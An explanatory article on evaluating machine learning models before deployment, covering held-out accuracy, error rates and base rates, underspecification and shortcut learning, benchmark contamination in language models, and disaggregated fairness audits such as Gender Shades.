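# Interpretability and predictive accuracy in evaluating machine learning models before deployment

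## What accuracy measures and what a pre-deployment evaluation must decide

A machine learning model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a chest scan or a loan application, and returns a prediction, using a rule derived from examples rather than written by a programmer. Before a hospital or a bank uses a model, someone has to decide whether it is good enough. The evidence they usually have is its accuracy, the share of its predictions that are correct on a given set of cases. Interpretability research offers another kind of evidence, about what a model's predictions depend on or how the model computes them. Both kinds help an evaluator judge how the model will behave once people rely on it, though people often write as if a buyer had to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

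### The held-out test

In supervised learning, which covers most predictive models in medicine and lending, developers start from cases whose right answers they already know, such as scans with the eventual diagnosis or loans with a record of repayment. A training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match most of those answers. Accuracy on these cases proves little, because a model can get them right by memorizing them. Before training starts, developers therefore set aside some cases from the same source as the training data, called the held-out test set, and measure accuracy on those.

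The quantity an evaluator would like to know is the model's expected error, its average error over the whole population of cases. Nobody can compute it exactly. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as the error one would see on an infinite stream of further examples from the same source. The average error on the held-out set stands in for it:

estimated error = (number of wrong predictions) / (number of test cases) = 1 − accuracy

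Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions under which this substitution is sound:

- the test cases had no influence on the model;
- the test cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the same one the evaluator wants to know about;
- there are enough of them.

Sample size is the easiest to check. An accuracy *a* measured on *n* cases has a standard error of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), so a score of 90% on 1,000 cases has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. The condition about a common source is much harder to check. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes an attempt to meet it for CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs. The researchers built a new test set by repeating the steps used to create the original, but they considered the result only a close approximation because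 the distribution behind the photographs has no precise definition. A hospital that buys a model trained on another hospital's records is in a weaker position to meet this condition.

Accuracy on a held-out test set predicts future accuracy only if future cases come from the same source. The test also cannot expose a flaw that the training and test data share. Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives the example of a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on it may learn to label everything orange a basketball. It will score well on held-out images, where the orange objects are also basketballs, but it will mislabel pumpkins. A cue that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper connection with the task is called a shortcut, or spurious correlation.

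### Two kinds of error

Accuracy also lumps together mistakes that have very different consequences. Take a model that screens patients for a disease, and call a prediction of "ill" positive. A true positive is an ill patient whom the model flags, and a true negative is a healthy patient whom it clears. A false positive is a healthy patient whom it flags, and a false negative is an ill patient whom it misses. Four rates follow from these counts:

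- The **false positive rate** is the share of healthy patients whom the model flags.
- The **false negative rate** is the share of ill patients whom it misses.
- The **positive predictive value** is the share of flagged patients who really are ill. Machine learning texts usually call it precision.
- The **base rate** is the share of all patients who are ill, whatever the model predicts.

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 patients are ill. A model that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate but detects none of the 100 who are ill. A second model, with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%, is only about 95% accurate, but it is the only one of the two worth using because it detects 90 of them. The last column shows the second model in a clinic where 20% of patients are ill.

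| Per 10,000 patients | Always "healthy", 1% ill | Screening model, 1% ill | Screening model, 20% ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients found | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 1,800 of 2,000 |
| False alarms | 0 | 495 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| Positive predictive value | no one flagged | 15% | 82% |

Between the two clinics the screening model's error rates stay the same and its accuracy hardly moves, but the meaning of a flag changes completely. At the lower base rate about five of every six flagged patients are healthy. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, give the general formula. With base rate *p*,

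positive predictive value = *p*(1 − FNR) / [*p*(1 − FNR) + (1 − *p*)FPR]

where FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates. An evaluator who knows only those two rates cannot tell a clinic how far to trust an alarm until the clinic supplies its own base rate.

Most models do not produce a bare yes or no. They produce a score, often a probability, and the user flags every case whose score exceeds some decision threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more ill patients and raises more false alarms. Where to put it depends on what each error costs. If a patient has probability *q* of being ill, flagging them has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) times the cost of a false alarm, and clearing them has an expected cost of *q* times the cost of a miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice once

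*q* > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Hardt and Recht's derivation implies that a person who chooses the model with the highest accuracy is assuming the two errors are equally bad. If a miss is fifty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to about 2%. With that weighting, the always-"healthy" model in the table causes 5,000 units of harm from its 100 misses, and the screening model causes 995.

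To avoid committing to one threshold, evaluators often plot the share of ill patients found against the false positive rate at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and report the area under it (AUC). This single number can be the same for curves that differ at the false positive rates a user can tolerate. Hardt and Recht draw two such curves. If the user can tolerate a false positive rate of no more than 10%, they can find up to 80% of the positive cases with one and only 50% with the other.

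### What the evaluator has to decide

Better error rates solve part of the problem. A model with good overall error rates can still have the three faults that most concern an evaluator.

A model can score well on accuracy and still be unfair, either because its errors fall more heavily on one group of people or because its decisions rest on something like race. Molnar's textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* gives the example of a lender that wants to predict defaults but must also not discriminate. The training objective includes only the defaults. The model's stated probabilities can also be wrong. A doctor might act quite differently on a 55% chance of cancer than on a 99% chance, but accuracy at a 50% threshold counts both as the same prediction. Checking whether the stated percentages match what happens (calibration) requires a separate test. Finally, the model can be unreliable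 in new conditions. Google Flu Trends, which Molnar also describes, predicted flu outbreaks from search queries. People's searches changed, and the system missed many outbreaks. Models with equal test accuracy can differ in all these respects, a situation known as underspecification.

An evaluator can release the model, restrict it to certain uses or patients, send it back for repair, or reject it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes similar choices in *Manage*, part of a playbook for its AI risk framework. NIST asks organizations to determine whether deployment should proceed at all, and lists four responses to a serious risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. It also asks them to document any remaining risk to people downstream and to consider alternatives that don't use AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the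 framework, treats validity and reliability as necessary for trusting a system and lists safety, fairness and interpretability alongside them. Under the framework, accuracy figures should always come with test sets that represent the expected conditions of use. The 2023 text leaves the thresholds to human judgment, and NIST is now revising the framework.

These outcomes require different evidence. A low score can be enough to reject a model. To restrict a model sensibly, the evaluator has to know which cases it gets wrong. To repair it, someone has to know why it gets them wrong, or at least have a good guess. The most obvious argument for using interpretability before deployment is that it may help with repair.

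### What "interpretability" covers

A diagnostic test is a check that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, such as accuracy by subgroup. An interpretability method aims to show what a model's output depends on or how the model computes it. Some interpretability methods also use only inputs and outputs. Permutation feature importance, for instance, shuffles one input feature, such as patients' ages, among the test cases and records how much the model's error grows. It belongs with the interpretability methods because its result is a claim about what the model relies on.

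Molnar's *Methods Overview* also distinguishes between local and global explanations. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as the refusal of one applicant's loan, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves on average across a dataset. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs a local explanation. A release decision concerns thousands of cases that nobody has seen yet, so an evaluator who has only a handful of local explanations must justify generalizing from that small sample.

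The other distinction is between post hoc explanations and directly interpretable models. A separate method produces a post hoc explanation after training, and the model itself can be of any complexity. One common type, feature attribution, gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. A directly interpretable model, such as a short decision tree, is simple enough that a person can read its rule from the model itself. Unlike that rule, a post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model, so it needs to be checked separately.

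A model with a simple form can still be hard to understand. Lipton separates three things that people mean by a transparent model: that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, that each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, or that the training algorithm has known properties, such as always reaching the same solution. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, has a training algorithm with known properties. But if it has thousands of features, a person can't work through the calculation in reasonable time. Its weights can also be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

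Lipton argues more broadly that people use "interpretability" to refer to several aims. They may want to trust a model, find causes in data, know whether a model will work in new settings, give a human decision-maker useful information, or make sure that decisions are fair. In each case, he argues, the score does not fully match the real goal. The usual metrics are calculated only from predictions and correct answers, so anyone who has the score and still wants an interpretation must care about something the score doesn't measure.

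That inference seems right, but it doesn't show that an interpretability method will supply what is missing. Someone worried about fairness might do better with error rates by group, and Lipton suggests that richer performance metrics could capture some of what is missing. He also observes that if trust just means confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy.

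The same explanation can also serve one aim and fail another. Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) reports that Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, distinguishes three kinds of explanation: an engineer's account of how a model works, a causal account of why an input leads to an output, and whatever information makes a user willing to rely on the model. He cites a model of hospital mortality that gave weight to visits by a priest. Pointing to those visits correctly explained how the model worked, but it didn't identify a cause of death, and Shah worries that it would put doctors off a model whose predictions were accurate. People disagree about whether users need explanations at all, but an evaluator who asks for one should at least say which kind and for what purpose.

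### When the model has no single task

A screening model is used for one task, and an evaluator can collect cases of that task. A general language model, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, and people then use it for contracts, medical questions and software. Because its uses vary so much, there is no single population of future cases to sample. Its "accuracy" is a set of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with a way of marking the answers. Separate benchmarks cover mathematics, science and code.

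NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the benchmark questions are only a sample of that universe. When NIST's statisticians analyzed 22 language models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. They also found that the same average can come from different patterns of error. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more likely to get the same logic problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next, while their results on the table problems varied more from question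 to question. Users can plan more easily for failures on a recognizable type of question than for random failures.

Most benchmarks are public, so outsiders can check the scores, but the questions can also end up in the training data, which breaks the condition that test cases had no influence on the model. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes a way to detect this. Researchers write new questions, show statistically that they could have come from the same distribution as the public set, and compare a model's accuracy on the two sets. If the gap exceeds the sampling margin, they attribute the excess to direct or indirect exposure to the public questions. This inference depends heavily on how well the two sets match, the same difficulty the CIFAR-10 researchers faced. Keeping the test secret is more direct, and NIST (2026) announced a program in July that runs models on datasets their developers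 cannot see.

Even a clean score on a set of questions doesn't by itself establish the broader claim people want to make. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so a good score on mathematics problems is reported as "mathematical reasoning". That step requires what psychologists have long called construct validity, which means that a test measures what it claims to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that where construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. Freiesleben and Zezulka suggest checking whether scores rise and fall with scores on related abilities and stay independent of scores on unrelated ones. They think benchmarks work best for narrow, well-defined problems,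 and that the broader an ability is, the greater the risk that a benchmark misses part of it.

Developers increasingly deploy these models as agents that carry out tasks, where consistency matters as much as average success. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment that Princeton researchers sent to NIST, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It proposes that evaluators treat reliability as an objective in its own right and measures it with twelve metrics adapted from safety-critical engineering. The researchers call their findings preliminary, and they used few benchmarks, but the findings are consistent with field reports of agents that performed worse in use than their scores suggested.

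## What equal test accuracy can conceal

Suppose a developer trains a model to diagnose a disease from one hospital's scans. Some scans show a lesion, and some carry a small tag that staff attached. Every scan has both or neither, and each feature matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases. A rule that predicts "ill" whenever there is a lesion scores 95% on held-out scans from the same hospital, and so does a rule that predicts "ill" whenever there is a tag. The two rules give the same answer on every scan, so no test set from that hospital could distinguish them, however large.

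In a second hospital, staff attach tags at random and half the patients are ill. The lesion rule still scores 95% there, but the tag rule scores only 50%.

This is a case of underspecification, and a little algebra shows how chance decides which rule the developer gets. Let *L* be +1 if there is a lesion and −1 if there isn't, and let *T* be the same for the tag. A simple model computes

score = *wL* + *vT*

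and predicts "ill" if the score is positive. Because *L* = *T* in every training image, the score there is just (*w* + *v*)*L*, and training can settle only the sum of the two weights. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. The two weights get identical nudges because their inputs are identical, so the difference *w* − *v* never moves from its random starting value. When the lesion and the tag disagree in the second hospital, the score becomes (*w* − *v*)*L*. The model then follows the lesion if *w* happened to start above *v*, and the tag if it started below. About half of all training runs would produce a model that is 95% accurate in the second hospital, and the other half a model that is 50% accurate. Their held-out scores would be the same.

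Suppose instead that the tag matches the diagnosis in 98% of the first hospital's cases, while the lesion still matches in 95%. A model that ignores the tag can't score above 95% on the held-out test. A developer who picks the most accurate model will pick one that uses the tag, whatever the starting weights were.

### Shortcuts that really do predict the answer

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call failures like the 98% tag structural, because a model can score well on the training data by learning the wrong rule. They cite a skin cancer image model that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they already judged to be cancerous, so it predicted cancer very well in the archived images. But such a model is meant to help doctors make that judgment, so they would use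 it before drawing any ink.

A model's held-out score can rise while its performance on unbiased data falls. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment that varied how reliably color predicted vehicle type in pictures of buses and trucks. When the researchers raised that setting from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%.

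*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network trained to detect hip fractures in X-rays. On an ordinary test set, it reached an AUC of 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. Other networks trained on the same X-rays predicted the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority with an AUC of 0.79. Facts about the hospital's handling of the patient, such as the scanner and the priority, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without any image. A network that picked up traces of those facts in the pixels would therefore improve its score without detecting any broken bone.

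The researchers built new test sets from the same data to find out how much the fracture model depended on such cues. They chose fracture-free X-rays whose recorded variables resembled those of the fracture cases, so that the variables no longer predicted whether an X-ray showed a fracture.

| Test set | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.78 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables (adding body mass index, pain and recent falls) | 0.67 |
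| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The last figure has a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so the model did no better than guessing on that test. The matching covered the hospital variables together, so the result doesn't isolate the scanner's effect. It also doesn't mean that fracture detectors in general can't detect fractures. When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the procedure on another team's model, the AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on.

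A shortcut of this kind can do some harm even in the hospital that supplied the training data. A doctor who knows that a patient has fallen counts the fall twice by also relying on the prediction of a model that has partly inferred it from the image. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's prediction with the patient variables as if the two were independent. The combination reached an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but the image model's held-out score does not show it.

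### When chance picks the rule

Every copy of a model trained on the 98% tag has the same defect, but with the 95% tag only some copies do. D'Amour and colleagues set out to show that this kind of variation between copies is common in practice.

Their definition starts from the set *F* of all models that a training procedure could return. Let *R*(*f*) be the expected error of model *f* on the population that supplied the training data. The near-equal models are

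*F*\* = { *f* in *F* : *R*(*f*) ≤ τ }

where the threshold τ is just above the lowest error that any model in *F* achieves. The procedure is underspecified if *F*\* contains many models, and this becomes a practical problem when they behave differently on cases from elsewhere. Other researchers know almost the same set as the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, explain that the older term has no particular connection with unfamiliar data, whereas underspecification is about exactly that.

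Nobody can list every member of *F*\* for a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled it:

1. Train the same model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such as the starting weights.
2. Confirm that the copies have nearly equal held-out scores.
3. Give each copy a stress test, which is an evaluation on cases chosen to check one required behavior, and compare the results.

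They looked for variation in how the copies performed on each stress test. If all the copies do equally badly, the cause may well be structural, but if some do well and others badly, something arbitrary determined the behavior rather than the training data. The table gives results from two of their domains, images and language (SD is the standard deviation across copies).

| Copies | Held-out test | Stress test |
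|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers (ResNet-50) | 75.9% correct, SD 0.11 points | Pixelated images: 19.7% correct, SD 2.4 points |
| 30 larger image classifiers (BiT) | 86.2% correct, SD 0.09 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% correct, SD 1.9 points |
| 100 BERT language models, judging whether sentences are similar | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Reliance on gender: 0.3 to 0.7 |
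| 100 BERT language models, working out whom a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Reliance on gender: 0.26 to 0.51 |

The accuracy of the first classifier's copies varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. Picking the copy with the best held-out score would not have helped, because the correlations between held-out and stress-test scores were too weak to distinguish from zero. The larger classifier was trained on about 300 million extra images and was much more accurate on every test, but its copies still varied in accuracy.

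For the language models, the researchers measured how similar each model rated sentences such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking", then repeated the comparison with "a man is walking". The difference between the two similarity scores measures how strongly a model links the profession with women. The figures for reliance on gender are correlations between the strength of that link, or its equivalent in the pronoun task, and the share of each profession's workers who are women. A developer who trained one such model could have got a correlation of 0.3 or 0.7 with much the same accuracy.

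The medical results are similar, but the samples are smaller. Ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Among ten copies of a skin-condition model, accuracy varied noticeably within some skin types, but the variation looked larger than sampling noise for only one of them, and D'Amour and colleagues call that result exploratory. They also examined a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Shifting the recorded time of day and removing blood tests unrelated to the diagnosis made the copies' scores lower and more scattered, so some copies depended on the hospital's routines far more than others.

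Equal test accuracy can also conceal differences between simple models. Genetic risk scores are usually linear, and many of the gene variants they could use are near-duplicates within a given population. Researchers built 1,000 risk scores for eye pressure by choosing different variants from each set of near-duplicates. The scores performed about equally well on British test data, but their performance varied widely on people outside the British group. The rank correlation between performance on the British data and performance outside that group was only 0.135.

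The two mechanisms differ in how repair affects the held-out score. Removing a structural shortcut lowers the score, as dropping the 98% tag would lower it to 95%, so a developer who is judged on that score has a reason to leave the shortcut in. An underspecified model can in principle be replaced with a better member of *F*\* without lowering the score. In a preliminary test, D'Amour and colleagues retrained the kidney model without the time of day and got the same held-out performance.

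### Evidence from newer models

These experiments used models that are now old. Recent results suggest that larger models and more data reduce the problem.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted Granite-Speech-2B, a speech-recognition system built on a language model, six times, using a different random seed each time. On held-out recordings from the same source as the training data, the share of words the copies got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many volunteers, it differed by up to 8.57 points, and the copy with the best held-out score did worst. All six copies started with identical weights, so the seed could affect little beyond the order of the training examples and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. A version four times as large,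 adapted with three seeds, showed the same pattern, with spreads of 0.06 points on the held-out recordings and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

The seed also changed how fair the system looked. Black speakers had the highest error rate in one of the test collections, and that rate varied by 4.68 points across the six copies. The margin of error that researchers normally report was 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for the choice of test recordings but not the choice of seed. More than doubling the training data and making it more varied reduced the seed's effect on most measures but did not remove it. These results come from one family of models and from English speech, and six copies give only a rough estimate of the spread.

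Error bars that omit variation between seeds also affect comparisons between products. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds this variation to an existing estimate of how often medical-imaging papers wrongly claim that a new model beats an old one. In its simulations, researchers need more evidence to make that claim once the variation is included.

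Some evidence suggests that larger models vary less from one training run to another. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much next-word probabilities differ between language models trained with different seeds. The larger models' predictions became more similar again late in training, but the smaller models' never did. However, predictions were more similar for common words than for rare ones, and an average over ordinary text is closer to a held-out test than to a stress test. Retraining a frontier language model many times to measure this variation would be extremely expensive, so evidence about the largest models will probably remain indirect.

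### Leaked test questions

Language models can also get misleading scores because benchmark questions have leaked into their training data. A model that has memorized an answer has in effect learned a shortcut, since the question's wording predicts the answer on the test but doesn't help with new problems.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, treat a benchmark score as part true performance and part contamination. If a model would honestly answer a share *a* of the questions, and it has memorized the answers to a share *c* that are of typical difficulty, then

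score = (1 − *c*)*a* + *c*

With *a* = 60% and *c* = 30%, the score is 72%, but the inflation depends on which questions leaked. If the model would otherwise have failed all of the memorized 30%, the score is 90%, and deleting those questions from the test leaves 60 right out of 70, or 86%, which is still far above 60%. If it would have answered them all correctly anyway, the score stays at 60%.

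Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for leaked questions by giving models the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, a public set of competition problems, and letting them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reproduced the rest of the question word for word in 54.6% of cases and answered 53.6% of the questions correctly from the partial text. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark, its figures were 0.0% and 2.0%. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, scored 3.8% and 2.4% on MATH-500. The leak had already misled other researchers, who reported that rewarding Qwen models at random during training improved their mathematics. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training with freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought steady improvement.

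A model might complete a question because the ending is easy to guess, so the completion test needs checking. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, ran it on recent competition problems, most of which the models could not have seen in training. Given 60% of the question, no model reproduced the rest exactly, which supports the finding about Qwen. Given 80%, models matched the rest exactly in 8.6% of attempts, often because only a stock phrase such as "Find m+n" remained. The test also seems to miss contamination. Models that other developers had built on Qwen2.5-Math showed almost no word-for-word recall, though they may have kept the benefit of the leaked answers. Anand concludes that a clean result is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

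Controlled experiments show how much exposure to test questions it takes to raise a model's scores. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores barely changed up to about ten copies, then jumped to the ceiling at around 100. They fell back to roughly zero when the researchers reworded the questions or changed the numbers in them, which showed that the models had learned no mathematics from the leak. In *Hubble* (2025), which used larger models and mostly multiple-choice questions, a single copy was enough to raise accuracy on the leaked items of three benchmarks, with little or no gain on unseen items. The difference is probably due in part to the format, since picking an option requires much less memorization than writing out a whole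 solution. In both experiments, training on more fresh text weakened the effect.

Frontier models have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software-repair tasks from public code, and most leading developers once reported their scores on it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's staff had judged almost impossible. One task required a setting with a particular name that the description never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software release that had introduced that setting. OpenAI then probed GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce the official fix or details of the task text for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting the score. The audit also found that some correct solutions had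 counted as failures, because 59.4% of the 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed had faulty tests or descriptions. OpenAI doesn't estimate the net effect on anyone's score.

Wei and colleagues propose that developers add a few test questions to the training data at known rates and use them to learn what memorization looks like in that model. In simulations, about ten questions were enough to calibrate the simpler memorization detectors, and the corrected scores were closer to the truth than the raw ones. The detectors were nearly perfect for questions that appeared dozens of times in the training data, but little better than chance for questions that appeared once. Only the developer can add the questions, so an outside evaluator would need the developer's cooperation.

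### Would better test data be enough?

These are largely failures of test data, and a better accuracy test would have caught most of them. Measuring accuracy on images from the second hospital distinguishes the lesion rule from the tag rule without anyone looking inside either model. Badgeley and colleagues exposed the fracture model's weakness with an ordinary performance measure on a better-chosen set of X-rays. An evaluator can almost completely solve the problem of leaked questions by writing new ones and keeping them secret, without knowing which old ones leaked.

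An evaluator who can test on a random sample of the cases the model will meet in use doesn't need to know about the tag either. The score will drop to 50%, which is reason enough to reject the model. But such samples are hard to get before release. A clinic that tested the skin-cancer model on its own archive would find the same kind of ink marks on the same kinds of lesions, because its own doctors had put them there. Even though the archive is local and recent, its pattern of ink marks would differ from the pattern the model will meet in use.

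Otherwise somebody has to decide which conditions to vary, and that takes knowledge the data don't contain. The X-ray test worked because the hospital had recorded the scanner, the priority of the order and a dozen other details of its routine, and because the researchers suspected that these mattered. An evaluator who matched patients only on age and sex would have seen the AUC fall from 0.78 to 0.76 and might well have approved the model. Teney and colleagues make the general point that, without further assumptions, an evaluator can't tell from held-out accuracy which model will stay accurate elsewhere, and that the right assumption changes with the task. A model that identifies birds should use shape and ignore color and background, but color may be more useful for identifying traffic signs.

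Passing one stress test is also weak evidence that a model will pass another. Among the BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues tested on logical relations between sentences, results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated, so a model that handled misspellings well might handle negation badly. Tests by subgroup and under changed conditions can therefore miss failures in subgroups and conditions that the testers did not include. Many benchmarks for shortcuts start from a cue that researchers have already identified. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) instead collects a wide range of real images on which misleading cues cause models to make errors, and the best vision-language model it tested got 37.9% right.

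Teney and colleagues offer a method that partly removes the need to anticipate specific shortcuts. They train several models at once and penalize them for responding to the same features, which pushes each toward a different rule that fits the data. In one example, three of their models gave the same answer to a question about a photograph while relying on different parts of it. The method can reveal that several rules fit the data before anyone has thought of a particular shortcut. Someone who understands the task still has to choose among the rules, and the method does not show whether explanations of a model's behavior can help that person notice a fault they did not suspect.

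D'Amour and colleagues warn that a good stress test result applies to the individual trained model, not to the method or data behind it. If a vendor retrains the model with the same code and records, the hospital receives another member of *F*\* and has to run its tests again.

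## Testing performance by group and under changed conditions

To stress-test a model, an evaluator can split its results by group, run it on data from changed conditions, or change one detail of an input and see whether the output changes. A buyer can run all three diagnostic tests on a vendor's product without access to the model's internal workings.

| Test | What goes in | What the evaluator computes | What counts as failure |
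|---|---|---|---|
| By group | Test cases that record each person's group | Accuracy or error rates for each group | One group's result is below a minimum, or too far from another's |
| Shifted data | Cases from another place or period, or altered cases | The same measures, compared with the original test | Performance drops by more than an agreed amount |
| Matched pairs | Two versions of each case that differ in one detail | How often the output changes, and in which direction | The output depends on a detail that should not matter |

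Statistics can't supply the limits in the last column. People have to choose them, preferably before they see the results.

### Results by group

Suppose a test set contains 900 people from group A and 100 from group B, and two models each predict correctly for 920 of them.

| | Right in group A | Right in group B | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 855 of 900 (95%) | 65 of 100 (65%) | 92% |
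| Model 2 | 828 of 900 (92%) | 92 of 100 (92%) | 92% |

Group A has nine times as many people as group B, so Model 1's three-point advantage in group A cancels out its 27-point disadvantage in group B.

The figures for group B are rough because they come from only 100 people. Model 1's 65% has a margin of error of about nine points, compared with 1.4 points in group A. The gap between the groups is clearly real, but it could be anywhere from 20 to 40 points. Model 2's equal scores don't establish that it is equally accurate in both groups, because the data are also compatible with a gap of five or six points in either direction. An evaluator would need about 700 people from group B to measure Model 2's accuracy there to within two points.

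Error rates are even harder to measure because each is calculated from only part of the group. If 20 of the 100 people in group B are ill and a model misses four of them, its false negative rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%.

Researchers call this kind of test a disaggregated evaluation. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out that the idea is simple but that design choices affect the results and the conclusions people can draw from them. One such choice, how finely to divide people into groups, mattered a great deal in the best-known audit of this kind.

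*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label faces in photographs as male or female. In one existing collection of test photographs, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so the researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labeled each person by gender and skin type.

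| Error rate in 2017 | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Splitting the *Gender Shades* results by gender alone gives Face++ an error rate of 21.3% for women, which describes neither darker-skinned nor lighter-skinned women well. Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the study but accounted for at least 61% of each system's errors.

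These figures are out of date because all three companies have since released new versions. By August 2018, their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31% and 23% of darker-skinned women then. Publishing the results seems to have pushed the named companies to improve, but it did not fix the problem in the rest of the industry.

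Later audits have found gaps in other tasks. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) describes a large NIST evaluation of face recognition in 2019, in which false positive rates differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that such disparities remain in NIST's latest results. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) reports a smaller gap, with average error scores of 9.7% for darker-skinned and 8.5% for lighter-skinned people, but it uses a different measure from *Gender Shades*.

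### Which rate should be equal?

When false positives and false negatives have different costs, an evaluator has to decide which rate should be equal across groups. Using the screening example again, there are three common choices:

- equal false positive rates, so that healthy people in every group have the same chance of a false alarm;
- equal false negative rates, so that the model misses ill people in every group equally often;
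- equal predictive value, so that a flag is equally likely to be correct whichever group the person belongs to.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a short formula to show that if base rates differ between groups, a model generally can't have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate for each group, although each of these requirements seems reasonable.

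It comes from rearranging the earlier formula for positive predictive value (PPV), with *p* again as the base rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the only thing left that can differ on the right-hand side is *p*. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate, unless the model raises no false alarms at all. With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the numbers are:

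| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Healthy people flagged | 100 of 500 | 40 of 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

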